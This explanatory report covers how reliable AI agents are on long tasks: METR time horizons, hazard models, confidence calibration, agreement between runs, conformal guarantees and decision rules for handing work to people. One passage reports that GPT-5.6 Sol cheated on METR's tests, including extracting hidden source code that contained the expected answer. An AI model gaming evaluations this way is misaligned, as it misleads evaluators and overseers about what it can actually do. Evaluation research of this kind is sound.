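The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent with GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it succeeded about half the time on few of the tasks around that length.

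Ord had foreseen the effect of such a mixture. Suppose the hazard is constant on every task, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. Across all tasks, the 50% horizon is 2 hours 36 minutes and the 80% horizon is 38 minutes. Their ratio is 0.24, compared with 0.32 if every task had the same constant hazard. Failures on the hard tasks pull the average success rate below 80% early, while the easy tasks slow its later decline. The 99% horizon is also shorter, at about 95 seconds, compared with 136 seconds for a single constant hazard with the same 50% horizon.

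The same reasoning may explain why METR's human testers appeared to do better on long tasks than Ord's model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure were constant over time, they would have about a 6% chance of success at 12 hours, yet they were still above 20%. People may be better than AI agents at recovering from mistakes, but the testers also differed in skill, which alone could produce this pattern.

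In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the hazard for agents declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that survives the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that METR's curve can't establish this. He proves that whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could have produced exactly the same curve, and so could a mixture of tasks with rising hazards.

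Repeated runs of the same task help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, succeeding four times out of four on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on an equally difficult four-hour task. The 50% horizon for pass^4 (success on all four runs) should then be a quarter of the single-run horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which the pass^4 horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.4. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the hazard rises during the task, as it would if early mistakes made later ones more likely.

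Zhao's own analysis found no clear evidence of a declining hazard in any model, and METR's older data suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models. The newer data are less consistent, and the evidence of a rising hazard disappears for all ten leading models when he includes only tasks that METR timed with human testers. Zhao notes that the hazard might also rise because difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. To identify the cause, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths and deliberately insert errors. His paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though he reports checking it himself.

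### What the horizons can't tell

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would ruin the estimate. If design errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could complete more than 98% of them, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

The 99% horizon can't be reliably calculated from the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's logistic curve, extended to 99%, gives about seven seconds. Both are extrapolations, and they differ so much that a developer who needs 99% reliability has to test the agent directly on the intended work.

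The longest horizons are uncertain for a different reason. METR needs both tasks that an agent completes and tasks that it fails, and few of its tasks are long enough for the best agents. METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the new set as nearly saturated. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

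Scoring decisions can matter more than the number of tasks. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, according to R&D World. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. For someone who wants the work done, METR's usual rule makes the most sense, because an agent that extracts the expected answer has not shown that it can do the task.

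That November, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, though both figures are second-hand. The agents did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful.

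### Long tasks at work

METR's main tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and people can't step in during a run, as they often do at work. If a person checks a 100-step task after every ten steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step will get each group of ten right about 90% of the time, so the person will have to correct only about one group per task on average. Without the checks, nearly two out of three runs would fail.

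OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often the company's researchers intervened in its agents' work over the previous six months. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI system classified the sessions, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Because the figure covers only successes, it doesn't give the share of all long tasks that the agents could complete alone.

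The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

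These figures also fit a mixture of easy and hard tasks better than a single constant hazard. Tasks in the longer group take roughly twice as long, so Ord's rule would square the success rate and predict about 21% for October, well below the 35% that OpenAI reports. This slow decline also means that agents fail more short tasks than their success on long ones would suggest. Naam estimates that 80% horizons on real work are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools, so it depends partly on his judgement, but both figures are far below the hours that METR's tests suggest.

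An agent's success rate depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

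## Whether an agent can tell that it will fail

To predict which runs will fail, a person needs an estimate for each run, not just an overall success rate, such as 35% on one kind of work. An agent's *confidence* is the probability of success that it states or that someone computes from its behaviour.

### Scoring confidence

Confidence is *calibrated* when it agrees with the success rate, so that 80% of the runs with a confidence of 80% succeed. Let *c* be the confidence, and let *Y* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then for every value *p* that the agent uses:

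Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far an agent falls short of this. A tester sorts the runs into groups with similar confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its success rate, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (group's share of runs) × |group's success rate − group's average confidence|

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates the runs that succeed from those that fail. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

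AUROC = Pr(*c* of success > *c* of failure) + ½ Pr(*c* of success = *c* of failure)

An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, failures tend to have the higher confidence.

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*c* − *Y*)²

Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of runs. Agent C always gives a confidence of 0.7. Agent D gives 0.9 before every success and 0.6 before every failure.

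| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.115 |

Agent D's confidence is off by 0.1 on successes and 0.6 on failures, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. Yet it is far more useful than Agent C for deciding which tasks to hand over to a person. With a threshold of 0.75, Agent D's operator hands over all the failures and nothing else, whereas Agent C's operator hands over either every task or none, whatever the threshold.

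The operator has to know where to set the threshold. An operator who took Agent D's numbers literally and asked for hand-overs below 0.5 would never receive any. The operator can fix this by running the agent on tasks with known outcomes, then relabelling 0.9 as 1 and 0.6 as 0. This is called *recalibration*. It can't help Agent C, whose confidence is the same on every run.

### Asking the agent

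The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask the model for a probability. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this at several points in 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing about four files on average. A second agent using the same model estimated the probability that the first would succeed. Before the work began, the second agent could read the project's code but not run or change it. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change and was either simply asked for a probability or told to look for bugs first.

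| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models, since superseded, were badly overconfident, and their estimates barely separated good work from bad. Estimates made before the work did this slightly better than plain reviews of the result. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but the earlier estimates did better for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished change looks plausible and distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. For a task that involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimate beforehand was a 45% chance of success, because the agent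 might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing tidy code, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the code failed.

Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence but more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, a plain review put the chance that a one-line fix would work at 85%. The bug-hunting review found that a later function would discard the new data and put the chance at 25%, and the fix did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad changes. Recalibrating the plain reviews worked much better, with an ECE of 0.01 instead of 0.30. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell twice as far on bad changes as on good ones, which would be a real improvement in telling them apart if it held up in a larger test.

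Estimates made during the work were no better. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points). An operator who stopped runs when confidence fell would have stopped many runs that would have succeeded.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that every model tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among Claude models. When failure was costly, the models' decisions about whether to take on a task were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, so the bad decisions came from estimates that were too high.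 After failing at tasks within the same session, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions, while others did not.

### Confidence during a run

A warning is most useful while there is still time to act on it. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked agents after every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. They compared the agents' forecasts with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. This baseline can work because failing runs often continue to the step limit, while successful ones finish early.

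On ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents had up to 50 steps, the baseline distinguished successful runs from failed ones much better than the agents' forecasts did. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the forecasts. Llama therefore tended to be more confident on runs that would fail than on runs that would succeed. Recalibration brought Llama's ECE below 0.001, but only by replacing nearly every forecast with the same number, which made it equivalent to Agent C.

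The result was different on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Most runs took about three steps, so the step count was little help in predicting failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts were clearly better than the baseline at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, though they were much worse calibrated. Lin and colleagues present these tests to demonstrate how to evaluate confidence, not to rank methods, and three of their four models were small or mid-sized. A developer can still check any confidence signal against the step count.

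The agents were overconfident late in the run in all four combinations of model and task. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts on ALFWorld were on average 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Averaging over all steps partly hides the late overconfidence because errors in opposite directions cancel. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the work, but they measured it at fractions of each run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends.

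The ALFWorld results also show that a warning has to come early. Qwen's first mistake came about a third of the way through a run and Llama's about a fifth. Both models' average confidence in the mistaken action was above 84%. In roughly six in ten runs with a mistake, the agent later got back to a position as good as the one before it. But Qwen completed only 10% of these runs and Llama 8%, largely because the repairs used up the steps they needed to finish.

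Another way to forecast the outcome is to ask the agent for its confidence in each step and multiply these estimates. The result can be wrong even if each estimate is calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed only if the same coin toss lands heads. A confidence of 50% in each step is correct, but multiplying gives 25% when the true chance of completing the task is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the task can never succeed, yet multiplying still gives 25%. The correct method is to multiply each step's chance of success *given that all earlier steps succeeded*, but an agent that has overlooked an early mistake can't supply those chances.

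### Token probabilities and internal activations

If the provider reveals the probabilities of the tokens a model writes, they can be used to estimate the model's certainty without another run. A common score is the average of their logarithms over the whole output. This score reflects certainty about wording as well as content. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, for example, but the probability is split between them. *Semantic entropy* addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups. Grouping is harder for agents because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. Output length can also distort the average log probability, and agents' runs vary greatly in length.

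Average token probability had the highest AUROC, 0.82, of the five signals that *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) measured on 60 school mathematics problems. But the model got only four problems wrong, and the confidence interval ran from 0.475 to 1, so the true value could be no better than chance.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. To predict failure, a developer records activations from many runs, labels each run a success or failure, and trains the probe to tell them apart. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services usually lack. Lin and colleagues cite 2024 research in which probes distinguished questions nobody could answer from questions a larger model could answer. An agent would need that distinction to decide whether to ask its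 user or look something up. Few researchers have yet tested whether probes can predict if an agent's action is correct.

### Agreement between runs

Repeated runs give another measure of confidence, without access to the model's internals or its self-reported confidence. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), agents built on four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. The agents could search for documents, open them and submit an answer. When an agent followed only one or two different sequences of actions across the ten runs of a question, its answers were correct 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it followed four or more, they were correct 41% to 65% of the time.

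Disagreement predicted wrong answers with an AUROC ranging from 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are slightly inflated because Mehta reports the best of several measures of disagreement for each model. On 100 questions with three of the models, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. Combining the two did not improve on agreement alone.

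Mehta then had the agents answer only when three runs agreed.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

The method worked for three models but hardly helped the fourth, Gemini, even though Gemini had the highest AUROC. This is probably because the best predictor of Gemini's failures was how many different routes it took, and the filter compared only the answers.

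Agreement between runs can't reveal a mistake that an agent makes every time. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, the agents followed a consistent path to a wrong answer. Some of these were scoring errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer used an ampersand, but most of those Mehta checked were real mistakes. Agreement at the second step was also a weak signal of failure, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60, which counts against Yagubyan's suggestion to monitor just the first two tool calls.

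Running an agent three times to see whether its results match costs three times as much as running it once, and is safe only if the runs change nothing. An agent can safely look up a fact three times, but repeating a purchase could leave the user with three plane tickets. For tasks that do change something, a developer would have to compare the agent's plans before it acts, or run it in a copy of the real system.

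### Difficult tasks and bad runs

Agreement between runs gives one score per question, not one per run. Some of its predictive value comes from identifying hard questions. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between consistency and correctness weakened for GPT-5 and Llama and disappeared for Claude.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises this problem for monitors in general, because researchers often test them on pooled runs from many tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 95% success rate, and half are hard, with a 45% success rate. A monitor that detects only whether a task is hard will have an AUROC of about 0.80 over all runs, but 0.5 on repeated runs of any single task. An operator could use it to decide in advance which tasks to give to a person, but not to choose between two finished attempts at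 the same task. To measure whether a monitor can detect failed runs as well as hard tasks, a tester has to run each task several times and compare successes with failures on the same task.

### Risk–coverage curves

An operator who hands over the least confident runs has to balance errors against how much work the agent keeps. *Coverage* is the share of tasks the agent keeps, and *risk* is the share of those it gets wrong. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes.

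For Agent D, risk is zero at any coverage up to 70%. Beyond that, the tasks it selects must include some that it will fail, and risk rises to 18% at 85% coverage and 30% at 100%. Agent C can only choose tasks at random, so its expected risk is 30% at every coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises an agent's performance in one number, with lower values better. But an operator usually cares about one part of the curve, and two agents with the same area can have very different error rates there.

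GPT-5's results in Mehta's study give three points on such a curve. Risk is 20.4% when the model answers every question, 11.9% when it answers only if three runs agree (55% coverage), and 9.8% when it answers only if five runs agree (48% coverage). On 1,000 questions, the three-run rule would reduce wrong answers from 204 to about 66 and leave 448 questions for a person. A single run would have answered about 310 of those 448 correctly, so most of the hand-overs would be unnecessary.

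Small samples and tied scores can make a curve look better than it is. In one of Sethi's experiments, the 30 most confident of 50 answers were all correct. But the cut-off fell among eight answers with the same confidence, and accuracy could range from 96.7% to 100% depending on which of those the agent kept. The curve also counts every hand-over equally, although handing over a half-finished task may leave a person with more work than handing it over at the start.

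### Conformal calibration

The error rate at a given threshold is an estimate from past tasks. Conformal calibration uses a sample of past tasks to provide a guarantee about new ones, without assuming that the model's confidence is reliable. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies this method to agreement between answers.

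The system answers each question, say, ten times and ranks its different answers by how often they appear. A tester then checks a random sample of questions and records the rank of the correct answer for each, which is 1 if the most frequent answer was correct, 2 if the second most frequent was, and so on. Suppose the sample has 99 questions and the target is 90%. The tester sorts the 99 ranks from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If that rank is 2, the system returns its two most frequent answers to every new question, and this set will contain a correct answer with at least 90% probability.

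The proof uses symmetry. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 checked ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With *n* checked questions and no ties, the true probability exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1), or one percentage point here.

Users often want one answer instead of a set. Mouzouni therefore defines a *reliability level*, the highest target that the most frequent answer can meet by itself:

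reliability level = (number of checked questions whose most frequent answer was correct) / (*n* + 1)

GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on school mathematics. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 66.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

The guarantee is an average over questions, so it doesn't apply to each question or type of question. If the correct answer never appears among the system's sampled answers, no set built from them can contain it. Mouzouni finds that such questions account for the cases in which coverage fell below the target. An agent can ask for help when its set contains several plans. Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a 2023 method that has robots ask for help when too many plans remain plausible.

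A change in the task mix breaks the guarantee because new tasks no longer come from the same source as the checked ones. Suppose an agent's most frequent answer is correct on 98% of easy tasks and 66% of hard ones. If three quarters of the checked tasks are easy, overall accuracy is 90%. If only a quarter of the tasks users later give it are easy, accuracy falls to 74%, although the agent hasn't changed. Calibrating easy and hard tasks separately would protect against this shift, but not against a new kind of task or an update to the model.

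Steps within a run also fit poorly, because each step depends on the ones before it. Mouzouni's experiments used single questions. A developer who wants a guarantee for an agent should treat each run as one item and check a sample of complete runs.

Mehta found that requiring runs to agree did about as well as a conformal threshold, and counts it as an advantage that agreement needs no checked sample. But users still need a checked sample to learn how often matching answers are correct. With three matching answers, accuracy was 88% for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini.

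### Detecting a failure and repairing it

Many systems respond to low confidence by trying again. Sethi separates three claims about a confidence signal: it ranks right answers above wrong ones, it shows which answers to withhold, and acting on it corrects wrong answers. Even if the first two are true, trying again may not correct the wrong answers.

In one experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempted 30 tasks in a simulated household. Before each action, the system reworded the request three ways and checked how often the model chose the same action. If fewer than half of the rewordings agreed, it replaced the action with a new random sample. Average agreement over a run predicted success almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, so a person could have used it to decide which tasks to take over. But with resampling, the system completed exactly the same 11 tasks as the model did by itself,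 and it made 27 model calls per task instead of 6.

Sethi gives a formula for the effect of such retries. Let *e* be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, *r* the chance that a retry corrects a wrong answer, and *h* the chance that it spoils a right one:

change in accuracy = (share of answers flagged) × [*e* × *r* − (1 − *e*) × *h*]

Suppose a system flags 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong. If retrying corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 30% of the right ones, it fixes 12 answers and spoils 12, so overall accuracy does not change even though the system flagged 60 real errors.

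Tests of retries can easily be too small. Sethi also tried three confidence-based methods with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 60 school mathematics problems. None of them replaced any answers, so the comparison couldn't show whether replacement works. The model alone had made only four mistakes, and a standard significance test needs at least six changed outcomes in the same direction, so even a method that repaired every mistake would not have reached significance. Sethi could have found this out by counting the model's errors beforehand.

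On 60 household tasks with the stronger model, the confidence-based methods repaired some failures, but sampling several actions and taking the most common one repaired all of those and others. The extra attempts may therefore have helped more than the confidence signal did. Passing a flagged task to someone who knows how to do it should give a much higher *r* than another attempt by the same model, but that person's time costs more than a few model calls.

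## When handing over to a person is the better choice

Spending a person's time makes sense when it prevents a large enough expected loss. Suppose success at a task is worth *V*, failure costs *L*, and a hand-over costs *c*, which includes the person's time and any delay. The agent succeeds with probability *p* and the person with probability *q*. The expected results are:

agent acts: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*

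person takes over: *qV* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *c*

The agent should act when the first is larger, which simplifies to:

*p* > *q* − *c*/(*V* + *L*)

A booking might be worth $20 if it is right and cost $180 if it is wrong. If handing it over costs $10 and the person gets 98% of such bookings right, the threshold for acting is 0.98 − 10/200, or 0.93. An agent with a 90% chance of success would break even on average by acting, while handing over would gain $6. If a failure cost $1,980 instead, the threshold would rise to 0.975. It can never rise above *q*, the person's success rate, because nobody gains by paying to pass a task to someone more likely to fail.

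The rule assumes that somebody has to do the task. At a failure cost of $1,980, even the person loses $30 on average, so a user who can drop the task is better off dropping it. The rule also assumes that a failure costs the same whoever causes it, and that *p* and *q* describe the task at hand rather than an average over all tasks.

Operators have to estimate the costs themselves. For a content-moderation system, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculated the cost of review from the reviewers' time and hourly pay, and estimated the cost of a mistake as the revenue lost when undetected errors drove customers away. The cost of a mistake is much harder to estimate, but the threshold changes little with it when failures are expensive. In the booking example, doubling *L* from $1,980 to $3,960 raises the threshold only from 0.975 to about 0.977.

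An error in *p* can do more harm. Suppose the agent's true chance of making the $180 booking correctly is 85%, but it estimates 95% and acts. Acting loses $10 on average, whereas handing over would have gained $6. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in the agent's estimates always raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. They use a simpler version of the rule, in which the person is always right and a correct action has no separate value, so the threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*.

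The eight models tested applied very different thresholds by default, but training could correct this. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out the expected-cost calculation before deciding. It then followed the rule almost without error, even on a type of task it had not seen in training. When it wasn't told how accurate its prediction was likely to be, the model made up a figure and decided correctly only about 84% of the time. The arithmetic is easy to teach, so the main difficulty is still obtaining a trustworthy *p*.

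### From rejecting cases to deferring to a person

The rule comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a recognition system should decline to classify something. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the threshold by comparing rejections with errors. If a rejection is a fraction *c* as bad as an error, the system should give a label only when the label's probability exceeds 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the probability must exceed 80%. The decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so an agent's confidence needs to be accurate mainly around the threshold.

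Chow's rule gives every rejected case the same penalty, which would be appropriate if the person receiving the cases were equally good at all of them. *Learning to defer* drops this assumption. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) train a model together with a rule for passing cases on, using records of where the person tends to err. They prove that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the person's expected error is constant.

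Their example is a system that detects melanoma and is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at these, the system should make the prediction itself, even when its confidence is low. Suppose the system is right on 70% of unpigmented tumours and 90% of others, the doctor is right on 60% and 97% respectively, and *c*/(*V* + *L*) is 0.05. The system should keep the unpigmented tumours, since 70% is above the threshold of 55%, and hand over the others to the doctor, since 90% is below the threshold of 92%. An operator who handed over the cases where the system was least confident would do the reverse.

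A doctor's accuracy can also differ between groups of patients. Madras and colleagues argue that a system should defer less often for a group that the doctor tends to misjudge, since deferring would expose those patients to the doctor's bias. Their experiments support the method but use simulated human decision-makers.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, also show that a system should defer only if the expert's expected loss is lower than its own. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds a threshold *c*, so that the system defers only when the expert's advantage exceeds *c*. This version works with an existing model, so firms that buy models they can't retrain can use it. All these methods need examples of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers, but few firms have such records for the varied tasks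 they give to agents.

### The value of a question

An agent often needs only one fact from a person and can do the rest itself. The value of a question is how much better the expected result would be if the agent acted on the answer instead of its current best guess. The agent should ask when this value outweighs the burden of interrupting the person.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a user means Portland, Oregon, and a ticket to the wrong Portland would waste $300. Guessing would lose $30 on average. If answering a question takes a minute that the user values at $1, the agent should ask unless it is more than about 99.7% sure. But uncertainty alone doesn't make a question worthwhile. If the agent has no idea whether the user prefers an aisle or a window seat, but only middle seats are left, it has no reason to ask because the answer can't change the booking.

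Whether the agent should ask a question or hand over the whole task depends on how well it would do once it had the answer. In the earlier example, the booking is worth $20 and a failure costs $180. If a fact is missing, the agent could ask a question for $3 or guess, with a 60% chance of success.

| Agent's chance of success with the answer | Guess | Ask, then act | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
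| 97% | −$60 | $11 | $6 |
| 80% | −$60 | −$23 | $6 |

An agent that is missing a fact it needs for a booking should hand over to a person if it would still fail a fifth of the time once it had that fact. If it is otherwise good at bookings, it should ask for the fact and continue.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, trace this reasoning in computing to Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should use decision theory to choose between acting and involving its user. More recently, Suri and colleagues separated uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions. Asking the user reduces only the first kind. Gulati and colleagues found that the value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. An agent that learns which Portland the user means before comparing flights avoids wasted work, but if it learns this after buying the ticket,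 the answer can at best help it arrange a refund.

### Searching, asking or continuing

Wang and colleagues' own model, from October 2026, covers agents that notice they lack information and might be able to find it without help. Their running example is an agent that compares suppliers for a purchasing manager. The manager hasn't stated the longest acceptable delivery time, but it may appear in earlier orders.

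In each period, the agent can either search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as calculating each supplier's full price. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. The manager checks in only occasionally and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, notifications and answers each carry a penalty.

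Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Let *r* be the initial probability that they do, and *s* the chance that one search finds the answer if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

*rs*(1 − *s*)^*k* / [1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *s*)^*k*]

With *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure, 8% after three, and 2% after five.

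For an agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds: the number of failed searches after which it should ask, and the number after which it should stop searching while its question is waiting. In Wang and colleagues' example, a search costs 0.1, answering a question costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, and the manager is available half the time. Once the agent has asked, a successful search saves the cost of answering and an average of two periods of delay, for a total of 3. Another search is worthwhile while its chance of success is above 3.3%, and the agent should stop after five failures.

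The threshold for asking depends on how much a notification disturbs the manager. The agent should ask at once if the disturbance has a value of 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. The asking threshold can therefore be higher or lower than the other threshold, because the agent can avoid disturbing the manager only if it hasn't asked yet.

Wang and colleagues prove that it can be better for an agent to ask its manager sooner when it has other work to do, because the manager can answer while the agent works, whereas searching for the answer takes time away from that work. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, and the manager ends up answering in 50% of cases. With one period of other work, the agent should ask immediately, and the manager answers in 75% of cases. Letting agents withdraw their questions lowers the total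 cost but may also lead to more answers from the manager, because asking early no longer means giving up the search. An operator who judges agents by how few questions they ask would penalise both asking sooner and allowing withdrawals.

### When several agents share one person

One person may now supervise many agents, and answering one delays the others, so *c* should include this delay. Suppose two agents in Wang and colleagues' model can't proceed without an answer, and the person is available half the time. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The person should answer the more urgent question first, which makes the other agent wait two extra periods on average, for a penalty of 2.

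The hand-over threshold falls as the cost of a hand-over, *c*, rises. In the $180 booking example, if a queue raises *c* from $10 to $30, the threshold falls from 0.93 to 0.83. Agents should then attempt tasks they would otherwise have handed over, and the operator has to accept more errors or hire more people. Wang and colleagues mention that when OpenTable, a restaurant-booking service, is short of staff, it can adjust the point at which its customer-service agents escalate a case.

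The queue also affects which question the person should answer first. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, whose answer only the person has, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. Scoring each task separately can't give the right order in both cases.

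Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, its average cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its average cost was also 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking.

They also ran it with real language models choosing suppliers and a script playing the manager. The agents made no mistakes, so any difference in cost came from when they searched and asked. When the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, the method cost 11% less than one that ignored the queue. This figure is imprecise because each setting had only ten sets of tasks and the standard deviation was 27 percentage points, but it is close to the 9% saving the model had predicted. When the manager was always available and searches were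 expensive, the two methods cost the same.

In the model, agents never act on a guess, and every answer they find or receive is correct. A real agent might find an outdated delivery limit in an old order and choose the wrong supplier. The model also assumes that the chances of finding an answer are known, and that the manager's availability in one period doesn't depend on the period before. But many people check in for a while and answer several questions in a row.

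### Handing over partway through a task

An agent can also reconsider whether to hand over during a task, as it learns more about how the work is going. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyzes a small language model that updates its chance of success as it writes and can pass the task to a larger model. At the last step, the threshold for handing over is *q* − *c*/*L*, the same rule with *V* set to zero. Before then, continuing has an extra benefit, because the next step may show whether the small model is on the right track.

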